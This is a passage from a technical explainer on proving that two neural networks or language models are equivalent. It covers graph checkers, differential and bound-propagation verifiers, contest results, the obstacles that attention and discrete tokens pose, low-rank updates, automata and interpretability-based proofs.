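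TrainVerify instead translates both graphs into logical formulas for an SMT solver. Its developers reported at the SOSP 2025 conference that it had verified distributed training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). To keep the formulas manageable, it checks smaller versions of the matrices and relies on an argument that the result also holds at full size. Zulkifli and colleagues say that it can still take days on very large models.

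### Why these checks scale

The rule for a split multiplication is true for every matrix, so a graph checker can treat a weight matrix as a single symbol and ignore the numbers in it. It treats the prompt the same way. The proof proceeds one operation at a time, without dividing an input region or enumerating on/off patterns. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many different operations and arrangements the graphs contain. Llama 3.1's largest version has 126 layers with nearly the same structure, and Scalify reuses one layer's result for any other layer with the same form.

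This doesn't contradict the worst-case hardness of equivalence, because graph checkers search for only one kind of proof and can fail on programs that are equivalent. For example, attention scores are products of two vectors, a query and a key, so doubling every query and halving every key leaves the scores unchanged. The scores would match on EMERGE's example, but EMERGE could not derive a rule, because it needs both sides to start from shared inputs and the weight matrices no longer match.

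The checks also assume exact arithmetic, apart from the tolerance that EMERGE allows when it compares example values. If a model that Scalify has verified still performs badly, rounding or faulty hardware could be the cause, so engineers also need to test the running system. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that Amazon uses for training. One test runs a single training step and compares its gradients with a more precise reference calculation. The step fails if the relative error is more than four times the measured noise. Another test fills every parameter with an invalid value before loading the weights, which makes it easy to spot any weight that the program fails to load. In September and October 2026, such tests found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks, and 32 of these had caused no visible error. The tests cover parts of the system that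 graph checkers leave out, although they prove nothing about untested inputs.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

Once the weights differ, a verifier has to work with the actual numbers. The table compares networks from equivalence experiments with two language models.

| Network | Parameters | Equivalence results |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network | about 13,000 | VeryDiff settled 303 of 306 queries about pruned copies |
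| Digit classifier, 2 × 100 neurons | about 90,000 | VeryDiff settled 414 of 701 queries about a pruned copy |
| Digit classifier, 4 × 1,024 neurons | about 4 million | QEBVerif's quick bounds proved 27 of 150 claims about an 8-bit copy |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | none for the whole model |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | none for the whole model |

Verifiers can handle larger networks when they check one network at a time. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in the 2026 verification contest. Some of those claims covered changes to only one pixel, and others covered changes to all 150,528 input values. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) applied the same verifier to image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

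One of the contest's benchmarks uses two image-classifying transformers that are much smaller than these classifiers. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, take small images, and use a simpler kind of normalisation than language models do. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims in which every pixel could change by one grey level, with a limit of 100 seconds per claim. These claims were harder than average because the benchmark's organisers had removed those that a basic method could prove. Another entrant, ACT, reported a proof for all 200. However, the benchmark contains hardly any false claims, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the contest for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

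VGG-16 was easier to verify than these transformers, although it has about 1,800 times as many parameters. A network with many parameters can be easy to verify if few of its neurons switch on or off within the input region, or if it has few inputs. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Some of these generators also contain transformers. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 tasks.

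The contest also had a task set called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", which seems to be the closest to equivalence checking. The organisers had not yet received a description of it, but the name suggests pairs of collision-avoidance networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 tasks, proving 46 and finding counterexamples for the other 4.

Memory limits verifiers too, because α,β-CROWN normally needs all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided this work between two processors. One version, which divides both the weights and the bounds, reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on an artificial network with a single hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights. But it has to use plain ranges inside the divided parts, which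 widened the bounds by up to 792 on a digit classifier from the 2022 contest.

The other version divides only the stored weights and produces the same bounds as a single processor. It reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the neurons' adjustable slopes take up most of the memory, which dividing the weights doesn't reduce. Handling a layer with a billion weights is therefore feasible, but adding processors does not tighten the bounds.

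### Text has no small boxes

General verifiers work on boxes of inputs, and α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of them at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Boxes suit images, whose pixels can all change slightly, but a prompt is a list of tokens, and there are no intermediate values between two tokens.

A transformer turns each token into a vector, and a verifier could try to prove that two models agree everywhere in a box around that vector. If the box is small, the only real prompt in it is the original, which we could check by running both models once. Nearly every point in a box large enough to include a second word corresponds to no text. GPT-2's vectors have 768 coordinates, so the smallest box around the vectors for "film" and "movie" has up to 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, only two of which are words. The verifier would have to prove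 agreement on the whole box, and a counterexample would usually be a vector that no text produces.

The contest's text benchmark avoids the problem by verifying only a small classifier. A language model turns a sentence into a vector with 30 coordinates, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the vector into one of two classes, for example according to whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. Each input box contains the vectors of a sentence and several paraphrases. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 tasks, but their proofs do not cover the language model that produces the vectors, or paraphrases whose vectors fall outside the box.

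Inserted words are also difficult to handle because they move every later token to a new position, so two nearly identical texts can become very different lists of vectors.

### Attention multiplies uncertain numbers

In a ReLU network, the weights are constants, so a verifier makes errors only at unstable neurons. In attention, both factors in a product can depend on the input, as when queries are multiplied by keys to get the scores and, after softmax, the attention weights are multiplied by value vectors. Each multiplication can introduce an error at every pair of positions.

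Suppose attention averages two values that are both 10, and each score may be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The scores differ by at most 1, so each attention weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. The two weights always add up to 1, so the output is always 10. A verifier that bounds the weights separately does not account for their fixed sum, so it allows a total weight between 0.54 and 1.46 and an output between 5.4 and 14.6.

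Researchers have designed better bounds for these operations. Huang, Wei and colleagues, for example, use adjustable linear bounds for the products inside attention in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. But measurements on GPT-2 show that much room for improvement remains. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) studied how far the output of one GPT-2 block can depart from a straight-line approximation. Its analysis predicts that bounds from CROWN, the basic method behind α,β-CROWN, exceed the true maximum by a factor of 33 to 722, with a median of 140. The measured errors were at least as large as the analysis implies. The paper also tests a method based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. This method takes a median of 10 seconds per bounded quantity if the query is fixed and 22 seconds if it varies, whereas CROWN takes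 0.01 to 0.02 seconds.

### Depth, and small changes everywhere

These errors grow from layer to layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to prove claims about individual attention heads in GPT-2 using polynomial zonotopes, which can represent products of variables. In the second of the model's 12 layers, with input changes of size 0.001, this method certified 47.9 percent of the claims of one type, while CROWN certified 0.2 percent. If each layer made the bounds 10 percent wider than they should be, they would be about 3 times too wide after 12 layers and about 160,000 times too wide after 126.

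Differential verification avoids much of this error if the two models have nearly the same weights, but fine-tuning and quantization usually change weights throughout the model. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs between −1 and 1 and each of its weights changes by 0.0001, its value can move by 0.41 in the worst case, when all the effects add up. If the signs of the changes are random, the typical effect is at most about 0.0064. A sound bound has to allow for the worst case at every neuron unless the verifier can rule it out. On the rice classifiers, difference tracking lost much of its advantage when the weight changes totaled more than 100. In a model with 7 billion weights, changing each one by 0.0001 gives a total of 700,000. The totals are not directly comparable because the rice classifiers are much smaller, but a language model has many more places where errors can build up.

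### Copies that are meant to differ

Engineers fine-tune a model to change what it does, so a claim that the fine-tuned copy agrees with the original on every prompt is nearly always false. Running both models on one prompt from the fine-tuning data will usually refute it. Engineers would rather know that the model has changed only where they intended, for instance that training on medical questions has not affected its answers about tax. To prove this, they would first have to define "medical question" precisely enough for a solver to use.

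Quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs, but a small rounding error can still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Delta-top-1 equivalence would exclude these near ties, but VeryDiff's way of handling confidence works badly with a large vocabulary. The score gap it uses for δ = 0.9 guarantees a confidence of at least 0.69 with five labels, but only 0.00018 with 50,000 tokens. The verifier would therefore have to prove agreement on many prompts where the reference model is not confident at all.

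Small differences between two models also build up as they generate text. Suppose that for every prompt the models' probabilities are close enough that we can draw a token from each with a 99.9 percent chance of a match. The chance that two 1,000-token texts match could still be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A guarantee for single tokens therefore has to be very tight to be useful for whole answers.

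### Proofs for a chosen set of prompts

If a claim covers a finite list of prompts, we can prove it by running both models on all of them, provided the arithmetic is fixed. This is feasible for the million questions of the form "a + b =" with a and b between 0 and 999. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a sentence with one blank gives 50,000 prompts. Two blanks give 2.5 billion, which takes a lot of compute but is possible for small models. Three blanks give 1.25 × 10¹⁴, so we need some way of handling many prompts at once.

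*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) starts from a finite set of prompts and a few candidate answer tokens. The method extracts a circuit, the part of the transformer that seems to perform the task, and turns claims about it into a form that a solver can check, including the claim that the circuit is functionally equivalent on those candidate tokens. Comparing verified circuits from two models could be much easier than comparing the full models. The result would hold only for the chosen prompts and tokens, so its value depends on how well they represent the task.

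### Small updates to a large model

Many engineers fine-tune a model by adding a low-rank update to some of its matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 update to it is the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix B and an 8-by-4,096 matrix C, which together have 65,536 numbers. In the identity used by differential verification, the change that this layer adds is B·(C·h′), where h′ is the layer's input. A verifier would therefore have to bound only eight numbers, the entries of C·h′, to describe that change.

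If an update changes only the output matrix, we can get a useful guarantee without a verifier. Language models normalise the last hidden vector before they multiply it by this matrix. With 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2, the normalised vector has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7, if we ignore the learned scale and shift. If an engineer rounds only the output matrix and moves each row by a distance of at most 0.001, no score can change by more than 0.001 × 27.7 ≈ 0.028. This proves epsilon-equivalence for ε = 0.03 over every prompt, and the proof would be just as easy for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

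The argument works because nothing nonlinear comes after the change. If the engineer changes an earlier matrix, the difference passes through attention and ReLU-like functions in every later layer, and the bounds again become too loose. Low-rank updates usually affect many layers, and quantization usually affects nearly all of them. No published tool seems to use the structure of such updates to prove two full language models equivalent. Updates confined to the last few layers look like the most promising place to start.

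### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Another approach is to convert transformers to automata, which are much easier to compare. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* does this for a transformer with one attention layer. It first rewrites softmax attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps two running totals, one for the weighted values and one for the weights. The rewriting is exact, but it assumes that the query is known from the start. In a language model, the query comes from the last token, so a machine that reads from left to right would need separate totals for every possible last token.

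The next step uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the beginning and ending joined together. If the output is simply the length of the string, the table for beginnings and endings of length 0, 1 and 2 is:

| | Ending 0 | Ending 1 | Ending 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beginning 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Beginning 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
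| **Beginning 2** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first, so two rows determine the rest. By an old theorem, the number of independent rows equals the number of states a weighted automaton needs, which is two here. If the table for a transformer has a few dominant patterns, a small automaton can approximate it.

Nobody could fill in this table for a real vocabulary, and the researchers did not run the method on real transformers. The second half of the paper gives a statistical test for whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as a known automaton. The test needs only samples from the model, but the number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of possible strings, which is about 10⁴⁷ for strings of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The test also measures the total difference in probability, so a model could pass while disagreeing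 completely with the automaton on rare strings. Automata could still help with models with very small vocabularies, such as those that read DNA or a communication protocol.

### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can be short if we know why a network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues turned such explanations into proofs about small transformers that return the largest number in a list. We can prove such a model's accuracy by trying every input, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 that means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, cases. These models give more attention to larger numbers and copy the one that gets the most. A proof based on this needs to check only how much more attention larger numbers get than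 smaller ones and whether the model copies each number correctly, which involves far fewer cases.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the weights more closely gave better guarantees. The main difficulty was noise, the small irregular numbers that remain in a matrix after the explanation has accounted for its main pattern. The proof has to allow for these numbers adding up in the worst possible way. Many small weight changes cause the same problem for differential verification.

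These proofs concern accuracy, but they can also show that two networks agree. If we prove that each of two models returns the correct maximum on at least 95 percent of inputs, they must agree on at least 90 percent. This holds even if their weights are unrelated, a case that differential verification cannot handle. However, the method only works for tasks with a precise correct answer, and most prompts don't have one.

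Wu and colleagues (2024) later extended the approach to other small networks, which learn to combine permutations. Their explanation gave a proof that was three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. This is progress on networks with hidden ReLU neurons, but a threefold speedup is tiny compared with the number of possible prompts to a language model. Proofs about language models would need explanations that cover nearly everything the model does, and no one has such an explanation even for GPT-2.

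### What AI provers could change

AI systems can now prove difficult open theorems, often in a form that a proof checker can confirm. They could find equivalence proofs that people and current verifiers miss, but only if a proof of manageable length exists. If NP and coNP differ, then for any given proof format, some pairs of equivalent networks have no such proof, however intelligent the prover. We do not know how often trained models lack one.

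Short proofs probably exist where the two models are related in a simple way that is hard to see from the weights. Doubling the queries and halving the keys is an easy case. More generally, in a model like GPT-2 we can multiply an attention head's queries by any invertible matrix and undo this in the keys. Every query and key weight may then be different, but the matrix is a short proof that the attention scores are the same. An AI prover could look for such relations, including ones nobody has described yet.

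A prover could also prove general theorems that apply to many pairs of models, such as a tighter bound on softmax or a bound on the effect of a low-rank update in terms of easily computed quantities. The longest part of the work would then be a calculation, which a program can do without writing out each step as a proof. If the prover has also proved the program correct, we can rely on the program's answer. The calculation normally still has to read all the weights that differ, but 405 billion 16-bit weights take up only about 810 gigabytes. For graph checkers, a prover could replace some of the random tests with proofs if it has access to the code inside the merged operations.

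AI already helps to write verifiers. Vibecheck, the verifier built with Claude Code, settled 3,108 of the 3,373 tasks in the contest's main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results there. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the program is sound. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is to require verifiers to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds. A small, trusted program could then check each proof, so it would no longer matter whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

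The obvious claims of equivalence are false for most pairs of language models, so no prover can prove them. Someone first has to find a claim that is true, useful and precise. AI could also help with this, by searching for prompts on which the models disagree and narrowing the claim until it finds no more counterexamples. The remaining claim might be worth trying to prove, although it could still be false.
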